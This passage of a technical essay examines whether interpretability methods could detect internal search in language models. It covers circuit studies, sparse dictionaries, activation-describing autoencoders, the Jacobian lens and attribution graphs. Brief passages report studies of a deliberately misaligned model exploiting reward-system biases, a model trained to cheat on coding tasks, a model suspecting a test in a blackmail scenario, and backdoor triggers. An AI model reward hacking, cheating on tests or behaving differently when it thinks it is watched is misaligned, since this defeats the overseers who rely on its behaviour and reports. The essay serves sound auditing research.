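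| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Multi-step questions, arithmetic, verse, safety tests | Which concepts a model could report and reason with (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*) |

Ready-made tools cover more models than the published analyses do. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, for example, supplies sparse dictionaries for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But a dictionary provides no evidence that a model lacks search until somebody uses it to examine the model on a prompt that might trigger search.

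None of these studies was designed to find general-purpose search. The planning studies came closest, as did an earlier Anthropic study that found planned rhyme words in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also checked whether models keep unused alternatives. The other researchers would have found search only if it happened to run on a prompt they had chosen for another reason and they noticed it.

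### One sentence pattern in GPT-2 small

The prompt *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to* should continue with *Mary*. This task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small across 100,000 such sentences and found that it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

To find out how, the researchers started at the output and worked backwards through GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention block. They replaced each head's activation with its activation from a sentence containing three unrelated names. If this made the right answer less likely, they then looked for the heads that influenced that head.

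*Interpretability in the Wild* identifies 26 attention heads that account for most of GPT-2 small's ability to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with *Mary*. The heads follow a simple procedure. Some detect that *John* has already appeared. Others use this information to steer attention away from *John*, and a last group copies the name that still gets attention, *Mary*, to the output.

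The network suppresses the repeated name and copies the remaining one, so it is following a rule about repetition. Picking between two candidates looks a little like search, but nothing in the circuit evaluates *Mary*. Because such a short rule solves the task, even a model that could search would not need to do so here, so the second condition probably fails.

The prompts are also less varied than their number suggests. Wang and colleagues made their sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. If a search runs on 5% of prompts and each template counts as one random prompt, there is a 46% chance that none of the 15 would trigger it. Since the templates share a single sentence pattern, they may be worth little more than one prompt, which would have a 95% chance of missing the search.

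The explanation is incomplete even on these sentences. Wang and colleagues did not study the MLP blocks in detail. Disabling any one block after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them together made the model unable to do the task. The circuit also failed the hardest of their own tests. When they disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads that don't normally copy it took over, an example of the hydra effect.

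The task remains popular because it is convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which applies sparse dictionaries to it, notes that the answer is a single token, the template varies in controlled ways, and earlier work is available for comparison. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) used the circuit to check a result from models about a hundred times larger, because other researchers had already established what each head does. These are good reasons to choose a test case, but they favour problems with short, known solutions over problems that might require search.

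### When the wording changes

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted the words *Mary was happy* after the mention of the store, so that *John gave a drink to* begins a new sentence. Both names are then repeated, so a procedure that removes repeated names has no name left to output. The full model still ranked *Mary* above *John* about 89% of the time.

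The circuit scored *Mary* above *John* by 2.72, compared with 2.12 for the full model. When the prompt mentioned Mary three times, the margins were 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the model. Because the circuit outperforms the model by this much, it isn't a faithful description of the model.

Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the way researchers test a circuit on its own, which is to cut every path outside it. The only path left into the heads that detect repetition came from the second *John*, so the circuit could not detect that *Mary* was repeated too. It got the right answer because the test had removed the information that would have interfered. However, when the team looked for new circuits on the longer prompts, they found all the original heads and most of the original connections (92% overlap for the first variant and 85% for the second).

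Automated methods have since found less consistent circuits. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from several templates and found a circuit for each prompt separately. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped a lot within each group but hardly at all between groups. They report that circuits also depend on the template in the name task, and in Pythia-160M. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, they doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for a task.

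Rai and colleagues varied the complexity, grammar and subject matter of four tasks, and tested whether the circuit for one variant reproduced the model's behaviour on another. Of the seven pairs of variants for the name task in GPT-2 small, none passed in both directions, six passed in one and one failed in both. Passing in only one direction could mean that one mechanism includes the other. Over all tasks and models, 43 of 136 pairs passed in both directions, 86 in one and 7 in neither. The circuits still had many connections in common, with a median overlap of 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways and 0.54 for pairs that passed both ways, where 1 means identical connections.

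Some of this variation may come from the methods. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes a name prompt for which a standard method couldn't find a circuit that reproduced the model's performance, though it found good ones when it started from paraphrases. The effect of wording also seems to depend on the task. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that rewording a rating instruction changed the circuits in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B about as much as drawing a new sample of data. The evidence is mixed, but the same components probably recur across wordings, with somewhat different connections between them.

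In another experiment, more relevant to search, Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks, addition and remembering what is in which box, into one dataset. The standard method returned a single circuit for Llama-3.1-8B that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 means matching the full model. Separate circuits for the two tasks scored about as well on their own task and badly on the other. A circuit can therefore look like a good explanation while combining two mechanisms. These methods average each connection's importance over all the examples, so a search that ran on only a few of them would barely affect the average and might be left out of the circuit.

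### Descriptions of activations in frontier models

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives one activation, from one layer and one token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which pushes the first model to include information about the activation in the description. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

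The descriptions helped researchers audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and Russian came up in the descriptions well before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples with prompts translated into English and responses left in the original language. In a separate test, automated auditors with access to the descriptions worked out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, without seeing its training data.

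One experiment comes fairly close to the test for internal search. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one. Descriptions of its activations mentioned the reward and both kinds of answer, but didn't indicate a choice between them. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized, and used the edit to change the activation at one token. The model gave odd numbers more often after this change, and a random change to the activation had less effect.

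So there may have been two candidates, and changing something like a criterion changed the choice. But a learned rule to give whatever kind of number the prompt rewards would produce the same result without comparing candidates. The experiment also doesn't show that both candidates stayed represented after the edit. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

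The description of the model as undecided could also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contain false claims about the input text at a substantial rate. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. Nobody can check claims about the model's internal deliberation against the input text.

The method also missed things that the researchers knew were there. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the misaligned model mentioned its concept of exploiting biases in its reward system, but descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. In a blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Descriptions of 50 random tokens per response showed this suspicion less often than the written text did, and even descriptions of tokens next to the written statement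 didn't mention it. A search that happens at a few tokens in one part of the network would be easy to miss in the same way. Describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a cheaper and more restricted tool, the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how a small change in an activation there would affect the final layer, at the same token $t$ and at later tokens $t'$. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

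$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Each token has a direction in the activations, and about 25 of these directions are active at a time. Together, these 25 account for at most 10% of the variance.

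Multi-step reasoning seems to depend heavily on this small part. To complete *The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is*, a model must first identify the animal. The lens shows *spider*, and when the researchers swapped its direction for that of *ant*, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, these swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each token, across many layers, reduced accuracy on these questions to nearly zero but hardly affected multiple-choice tests.

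The lens can also show sequential steps within a forward pass. As Opus 4.5 computed $(4+17)\times 2+7$, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers. If a network searched by writing nameable candidates into its activations one after another, the lens would have a reasonable chance of showing them.

The lens would be less likely to show the comparison between candidates. In one experiment, a model had to repeat or switch its previous choice depending on whether the outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". The prompt named both strategies, but the lens strongly showed only the appropriate one. Swapping the strategies changed the model's choice, so the researchers had found the result of a selection, but not how the network made it. Even if several candidates had appeared, the lens would have shown only a list of words, not how they relate to each other.

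### A search without words

The Jacobian lens finds only directions associated with single vocabulary tokens, so it would probably miss candidates that are partial plans with no names, or a measure of their quality that doesn't correspond to any word.

The July paper includes an example of the network using a quantity that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place. This requires tracking the length of the line, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long the lines were, and swapping them changed the model's answer but not where it broke its lines. The lens could also fail to show a measure of how well a candidate fits, particularly if the network had used it so often in training that the comparison became automatic.

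Natural language autoencoders are less restricted because they can describe ideas that take several words, and they may be able to read information that isn't stored along simple directions. But they still have to put what they read into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it. They also say their tool cannot currently reveal the algorithms a model implements.

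A wordless search might still leave some verbal trace. During mental arithmetic, the lens showed *arithmetic* and *math* as well as the numbers, so a search might show up as *compare* or *options*. Such words would be a useful clue, but their absence wouldn't mean much unless the lens had been tested on a network known to search. The July paper does not claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in the representations it studies.

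### From these models to others

Some evidence suggests that findings carry over between models. All the models in the table are transformers, and some mechanisms recur. Wang and colleagues found that the name circuit contains induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text and which researchers had first described in other settings. For the repeated-sequence task, Rai and colleagues' circuits passed in both directions for all nine pairs of variants, across three models from different companies. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model.

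But this supports inferring that a larger model has a mechanism much more than inferring that it lacks one. If a mechanism is useful enough for a small model to learn, a larger one will probably learn something similar. A small model might lack search because it has too few layers or too little capacity, so its lack of search is weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger. Latent planning appears to increase with scale. The July paper leaves open whether smaller models have an equally rich set of reportable concepts, a smaller set, or none.

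Training has also changed since GPT-2 and Pythia, which learned only to predict text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on long tasks, rewarding a model for completing work over many steps. Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied environments favour run-time search, which suggests that this change could matter. The July paper offers one relevant comparison, a model that its developers trained to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as *fake* and *trick* appeared in the lens after the model had learned from documents about cheating but before any reinforcement learning, which then strengthened them. But the researchers used 40 ordinary coding requests and read activations near the start of the response, so they would not have seen a search that begins halfway through a long task.

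Reinforcement learning that rewards long written reasoning might also encourage models to search in that text, which could reduce the pressure to develop internal search. A model that can write down its alternatives has less need to compare them internally. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its steps on school mathematics problems, removing word directions did much less damage than when it answered directly.

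Rare computation is harder to deal with, because examining a bigger model doesn't help if the prompts never trigger that computation. The work on Claude models improves greatly on the first condition but only modestly on the second. Its prompts often require intermediate steps, and a few offer a choice between two options, but very few require a model to compare several unfamiliar plans without writing anything down.

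## What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained

The third condition for finding search is that the dictionary captures the activations that carry it. Any part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce has no features or labels, so these tools offer little help in studying it.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by minimizing

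$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i\lVert d_i\rVert\right].$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction of the activation $h$ from directions $d_i$ with strengths $a_i$. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, training could lower the penalty by making the directions very long and the strengths very small. Raising $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some newer designs instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features, or penalize the number of active features. All of these designs train the dictionary to reconstruct activations from few features, without testing whether those features are the variables that the network computes with.

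The usual measure of what is left over is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\text{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\mathbb{E}[h]\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that does no better than always guessing the average activation. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 features active on an average token, so their FVU was at most 0.35. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an FVU of 0.15 at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, with about 160 active features. The two figures come from different models and settings, so they don't measure progress between 2024 and 2026.

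### What happens when the dictionary grows

A larger dictionary leaves less unexplained, but with diminishing returns. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries that Google DeepMind had released, with about 60 features active per token. If $W$ is the number of features in the dictionary, their fitted curve is

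$$\text{FVU}(W)=0.186+2.708\,W^{-0.317}.$$

The first term is constant at 18.6%, so the fitted FVU would stay above that at any dictionary size. The second term halves each time the dictionary grows about ninefold. The curve gives an FVU of 31.1% for a dictionary with 16,384 features and 21.9% for one with 1,048,576. Another sixteenfold increase, to about 17 million features, would lower it only to 20.0%.

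That floor is an extrapolation, and it depends on how the dictionary is used. When Engels and colleagues kept the same directions but replaced the SAE's quick method of choosing features with a slower search for a better combination, the new fitted curve had a floor of 13.6%. According to Engels and colleagues, Gao and colleagues had already found a constant term in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and had suggested that activations might contain something denser than a sum of a few features, such as random noise.

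To find out what the error consists of, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the error $h-\hat{h}$ from the activation $h$. Across the SAEs they tested on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, which they summarise as about half. They call the predicted part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed at about 12.2% of the total variance however large the dictionary was. In some other layers, it fell a little as the dictionary grew.

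The fitted curves divide the unexplained variance as follows. Absent features are those that a larger dictionary would learn.

| Features in the dictionary | Absent features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Unlimited, if the trends continue | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 18.6% |

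The linear part is probably less worrying. If the dictionary lacks a feature that has its own direction in the activation, a linear map can still pick it out, and so could a probe if a researcher knew what to look for. Training on a narrower range of text also seems to help. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general-purpose dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries trained only on clinical text. The clinical dictionaries had a smaller error on clinical text, and that error contained less linear structure. A dictionary trained on planning problems might likewise capture more of what the model does when it plans.

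The nonlinear part is harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues suggest that an activation is a sum of features plus a dense part that no small set of directions can represent. An SAE that has learned $m$ of the features then has three sources of error:

$$h-\hat{h}=\underbrace{\sum_{i>m}w_i y_i}_{\text{features not learned}}+\ \text{dense part}\ +\ \text{introduced error}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the direction of a feature and $w_i$ its strength. Introduced error is the error the SAE adds by getting the directions or strengths of the learned features slightly wrong. They tested the idea on artificial activations, which they made from an SAE's own output so that they knew every feature in them. When they added noise to the SAE's reconstruction to imitate introduced error, the estimate of nonlinear error rose with the noise (correlation 0.90). Adding noise to the activations themselves, to imitate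 the dense part, barely affected that estimate (0.14). They conclude that nonlinear error may be mostly introduced error.

If so, much of the 12.2% is the tool's inaccuracy and contains no undiscovered variables. That would make null results more reliable, though inaccurate strengths could still hide a comparison. If a network picks *accountant* over *bookkeeper* because their fits have strengths of 1.00 and 0.95, an SAE that gets each strength wrong by 10% could reverse their order, and a researcher would conclude that the choice had nothing to do with fit. The explanation is also tentative. The same test did not work on activations built from random vectors, and other differences between the two kinds of error were small. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error, for instance, had an FVU of 0.59, against 0.54 for the linear error.

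They also found that the tokens a small dictionary reconstructs badly are mostly the ones a large dictionary reconstructs badly, which suggests that dictionaries of different sizes miss some of the same things. A null result from a dictionary with a million features is therefore not independent of one from a dictionary with 16,000, even though the larger one is better on average.

All these averages come from ordinary text. Engels and colleagues used 300 passages and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. The error may therefore be lower on the short prompts common in circuit research, and nobody knows how large it is on tokens where a model is searching.

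### Why variance doesn't measure computation

An FVU of 20% means that the dictionary leaves 20% of the variance in the network's activations unexplained. This doesn't mean that researchers can see 80% of what the network is doing, because small changes in activations can have large effects on its computation.

Suppose that the activations at one layer have a total variance of 1,000, in arbitrary units, and that one direction carries a variable that is "yes" half the time and "no" otherwise. A "yes" moves the activation 2 units along that direction, so the variable has a variance of $2^2\times\frac12\times\frac12=1$, or 0.1% of the total. If everything else in the network adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 along the same direction, a later layer with a threshold halfway between the two values can misread the variable as rarely as about once in 3.5 million times.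 Yet omitting the variable from a dictionary would increase the FVU by only 0.001.

An unexplained 20% is 200 units of variance, enough for 200 such variables. Eight of them could identify any one of 256 candidate plans, and a ninth could record whether the current candidate is better than the best so far.

Real models seem to use small parts of their activation variance for important computations. The Jacobian lens showed that multi-step reasoning in Claude models depends on directions that account for at most 10% of that variance.

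In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proves the general point that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active features but preserve different readouts. A readout is a linear formula that estimates some quantity from an activation, much as a probe does. Deshpande's example has two activations with two coordinates each. One reconstruction damages the first coordinate, and the other damages the second by the same amount. Both reconstructions get the same usual scores, but a researcher who cares about the first coordinate would be much better off with the second reconstruction.

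The same paper works out what happens in a simplified setting where a reconstruction keeps some directions and drops the rest. Let $s$ be the variance along a direction, divided by the penalty that the readout pays for large weights. The costs of dropping that direction are then proportional to

$$\text{squared error: } s\qquad\qquad \text{lost readout: } \left(\frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2.$$

For $s=100$ and $s=10{,}000$, the squared errors differ by a factor of 100, but the readout costs are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.9998, because both directions were already easy to read. Training on squared error would drop the first direction long before the second.

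The variables of a search could therefore easily fit in the part of the activations that the dictionary misses, but this isn't evidence that they are there. A network made entirely of heuristics would also have rare features that its dictionary hadn't learned and features whose strengths it got wrong. If an FVU of 20% is about equally likely with and without search, observing it should leave the probability of search about where it was. It only limits how much a null result from the dictionary can lower that probability. A search also has to take in the prompt and change the output, so it would be surprising if the dictionary missed every trace of it.

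### Looking for features that should be there

A more direct check is to take something the model can recognise and see whether the dictionary has a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues did this with London boroughs. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, a reader's summary of their work, Claude 3 Sonnet recognised all the boroughs when asked, but they found features for only about 60% in their largest dictionary. London has 32 boroughs, so they found no feature for about 13.

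This dictionary had almost 34 million features, but about 65% of them never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of inactive features. They also found that a dictionary has to be larger to include features for concepts that are rarer in text.

Sparse dictionaries tend to miss rare features because the training objective averages the error over all tokens. A feature active on one token in 100,000 contributes a thousandth as much to that average as an equally strong feature active on one in 100, so a dictionary with limited space reduces the error more by learning the common feature.

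A sparse dictionary is probably more likely to miss the candidates in a search than the mechanism that compares them. A specific plan for an unusual trip may be active on very few tokens in the training data. If one mechanism compares plans for trips, proofs and chess games, it should be active much more often, so a dictionary would be more likely to learn it. A general-purpose search could therefore be easier to capture than a narrow one, although researchers might find the mechanism without being able to identify the candidates.

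Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs recover features when the true features are known. They generated artificial activations with 100 entries by combining 3,200 random directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and the correct target for how many should be active at once. They counted a feature as recovered if the SAE had learned a direction close to it.

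When all 3,200 features were equally common, one design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found just 3.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 6% of samples and the rarest on about three in a million. All four SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features.

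The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones, and crowding 3,200 of them into 100 dimensions reflects only a guess about how language models store concepts. The large gap between designs also suggests that some of the failure can be fixed. But the experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary contains most of the features.

An SAE's features can have sensible labels and work for steering even when its directions are close to random. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with parts of them fixed at random values. In one version, each direction had to stay close to a random starting point. This version explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for normal training. Its labels predicted which texts would activate a feature nearly as well (0.87 against 0.90), and editing facts by changing its features worked just as well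 (0.73 against 0.72).

"Close to random" may understate how much this version learned. Its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. Random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a turn of that size is enough to give a direction a cosine similarity of 0.6 with an initially unrelated feature. Versions whose directions or activation patterns stayed completely random did worse, explaining about 60% of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.63 on fact editing. Normal training clearly learns something, but a dictionary can still give readable labels and work for steering without having found the network's own variables. A list of sensibly labeled features with no sign of search is therefore weaker evidence that the network does no search than it looks.

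Korznikov and colleagues also cite results from 2025, including some from Google DeepMind, in which SAEs performed poorly on downstream tasks (practical uses of a dictionary beyond describing activations). Poor performance removes one reason for confidence in a dictionary, since one that had found most of a model's variables ought to be useful for many things, but it doesn't show that the dictionary has missed anything in particular. Korznikov and colleagues describe their own results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

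These recovery rates cannot be used directly as the probability that the third condition holds, because search variables may be easier or harder to learn than boroughs. But they do suggest how quickly that probability can fall. Suppose a search uses three features, one for each of two candidates and one for how well they fit, and the dictionary has an independent 60% chance of containing each feature. It would contain all three only about 22% of the time. The chance of detecting the search could be higher, because a careful researcher might notice it from two of the features and fill in the third by other means.

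### One feature or several

A dictionary that has learned the relevant information may still divide it up differently from the network. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes dictionaries for which two SAEs with the same directions can meet the same error bound while activating different features for the same input. In such cases, the reconstruction does not determine which set of active features is right.

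One common problem is feature splitting. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares SAEs with 768 to nearly 100,000 features on small models. As Engels and colleagues summarise it, a larger SAE learns some features that a smaller one lacks and splits some of the smaller one's features into several more specific ones.

Feature splitting could lead researchers to miss general-purpose search. Suppose a network uses one direction to represent how promising any plan is. A large dictionary might split that direction into separate features for promising chess moves, promising proof steps and promising routes. A researcher would see each feature activate on a different kind of prompt and conclude that the network has three mechanisms, when it has one. A larger dictionary would lower the FVU but could make this mistake more likely.

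Absorption is the opposite kind of error, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose a network marks every word it is considering with a *candidate* direction, and also has a direction for *accountant*. When it considers *accountant*, both are active at strength 1. If the two directions are at right angles and have length 1, a dictionary can represent this in two ways:

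- with both features, for a total strength of $1+1=2$;
- with a single feature that points halfway between them, at strength $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$.

Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second incurs a smaller penalty, so training favours it if the combination is common enough to warrant its own feature. The *candidate* feature would then be inactive on exactly the words where the dictionary had absorbed it. The researcher would see *accountant* and *bookkeeper* but not that the network was treating both as candidates, which they would need to know to recognise a search.

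Changes to training can reduce absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, for instance, nest smaller dictionaries inside a larger one and train each to reconstruct the activation by itself, which encourages the smaller ones to keep general features. They can also introduce a different error, called hedging, in which a dictionary with too few features merges features that often occur together. The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* suggests that training could balance the two errors better.

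Splitting and absorption make discovery harder, but they don't destroy information. In the example, a probe for *candidate* would probably work on the reconstructed activations if the researcher had already thought of the concept, but people mostly use dictionaries to find variables they haven't thought of.

### Running the model on reconstructions

Researchers can also test a dictionary by replacing the activation at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, running the later layers as usual, and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. The standard measure is cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability the model assigned to the actual next token.

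Papers often express the result as the share of loss recovered, compared with deleting the activation altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{deleted}}-L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{deleted}}-L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Comparing a dictionary's reconstruction with deletion can make the dictionary look better than it is, because deleting a whole layer's activations ruins the model. Suppose the loss is 2.0 originally, 12.0 after deletion and 2.2 with the reconstruction, so the dictionary has recovered 98% of the loss. The extra 0.2 still means the model typically gives the right token about 18% less probability, which would be a considerable loss of ability.

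Engels and colleagues used this test to compare the effects of the two parts of the error. They gave Gemma 2 9B the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear error, and measured how much of the extra loss disappeared. Later layers were sensitive to both parts, roughly in proportion to their size, with linear error perhaps mattering slightly more than expected. Based on the fitted figures, nonlinear error would therefore cause about 40% of the extra loss with 16,384 features and about 56% with a million.

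Researchers have disagreed about how sensitive language models are to the errors sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make when reconstructing activations. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation with its reconstruction hurts predictions more than a random change of the same size, and called the errors pathological. But a random change mostly moves an activation in directions that the network never uses. As Engels and colleagues recount, later researchers instead moved activations along the difference between two real activations, and compared with that change, the reconstruction was not unusually harmful. SAE errors seem to affect the network's predictions about as much as ordinary differences between activations do, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as harmless noise.

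Average loss is a poor measure of damage to rare computation. If a search runs on one token in a thousand and a dictionary ruins it, increasing the loss on those tokens by 2, the average increases by only 0.002. A more informative test would be to run the model on reconstructions while it solves problems that might need search. If it still solved them as well as before, the dictionary would have preserved whatever the later layers used, and a failure to find search among its features would be harder to attribute to the missing variance. If performance collapsed, researchers would know that the dictionary had lost something important for the task.

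Deshpande provides a small example of how the two kinds of test can disagree. The paper trains SAEs on GPT-2 small with an extra loss term that penalizes differences between what linear readouts can recover from the original activations and from the reconstructions. In three paired runs, the new SAEs reduced this difference by 10.6% to 11.4% compared with standard SAEs, without increasing squared error. On ordinary text, they preserved the model's predictions about as well on average as the standard SAEs did, but they did worse on the task of choosing between *Mary* and *John*.

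So better training can preserve more readable information at the same FVU, but the gain is uneven. The new SAEs were clearly better for about two-thirds of randomly chosen readouts, but every group of activations had at least one readout for which they were not better. In a separate comparison on a Pythia model, the new SAEs did not improve probes limited to a few features.

On artificial data, the method worked better when the training objective specified which readouts to protect. Distortion for new combinations of those readouts fell by 25%, from 0.176 to 0.133, without measurably worsening reconstruction. But to protect a network's measure of how good a plan is, researchers would need some idea of what that measure tracks. They could get that idea from a network trained on mazes or a simple game, where a conventional program can calculate the value of every move.

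## What circuit tracing leaves out

Even a perfect dictionary would only list what a network represents at each step. To recognise a search, a researcher also has to see how those representations affect each other, which is the fourth of the five conditions. The most developed tool for this is the attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one, using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024.

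### Building an attribution graph

An MLP block combines its inputs nonlinearly, so it is hard to say how much each input contributed to the result. Ameisen and colleagues get around this by training a cross-layer transcoder to imitate every MLP block in the model. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If $x_k$ is the residual stream at layer $k$, the feature strengths $a_k$ and the imitated MLP output $\hat{y}_\ell$ are

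$$a_k=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(E_k x_k),\qquad \hat{y}_\ell=\sum_{k\le \ell} D_{k\to\ell}\,a_k .$$

$E_k$ contains the directions that the features read, and $D_{k\to\ell}$ contains the directions they write. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalizes reconstruction error and active features. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

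The researchers then replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder and leave the attention blocks unchanged. This replacement model can run by itself, but an error at one layer changes the input to the next, so its results drift away from the original's. To study a particular prompt, they add the exact difference between the real and imitated MLP outputs at every layer and token. These corrections are called error nodes. They also freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale activations at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt.

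After these changes, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error nodes correct any difference, however bad the transcoder is, so the match doesn't show that the two models work in the same way.

Freezing makes the effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every route between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature sum to its total input. On the prompt *The person who checks a firm's books is*, for example, an *accountant* feature might receive 1.4 from *books*, 0.9 from *firm*, −0.3 from a feature for novels and 0.5 from error nodes. Its input is then 2.5. The researcher can trace the first three contributions further back, but not the last, because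 error nodes have no incoming edges.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output along all paths, keeps those responsible for about 80% of that influence, and then removes weak edges. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. A person then labels the remaining features and groups similar ones.

The finished graph is a hypothesis, which the researchers test on the original model. The 18-layer model completes *The National Digital Analytics Group (N* with *DAG*, and the graph for this prompt has edges from *Digital* and *Analytics* to features that promote *DA*. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each group of features in turn, and the *DA* features weakened as the graph predicted. Setting features to zero often changes the output too little, so they usually have to push them to negative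 values like this. They suspect that each group captures only part of the mechanism.

### How much a graph covers

Lindsey, Gurnee and many of the same researchers used the method to study Haiku in more depth in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The other published figures measure narrower things, and several come from a single graph.

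| Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | Error in imitating MLP outputs, 18-layer model | Average over layers, 88 features active per token |
| 21.7% | The same error for Claude 3.5 Haiku | Average over layers, 235 features active per token |
| 50% | How often the replacement model, without error nodes, has the same top next token as the 18-layer model | Varied text, only tokens that the original predicts correctly with under 80% confidence |
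| 0.80 | Completeness: share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes | One example graph |
| 0.61 | Replacement score: share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt, not to an error node | The same example graph |
| 0.70 | Completeness after default pruning | One example graph for another prompt |
| 0.72 | Rank correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of disabling it | 20 prompts |
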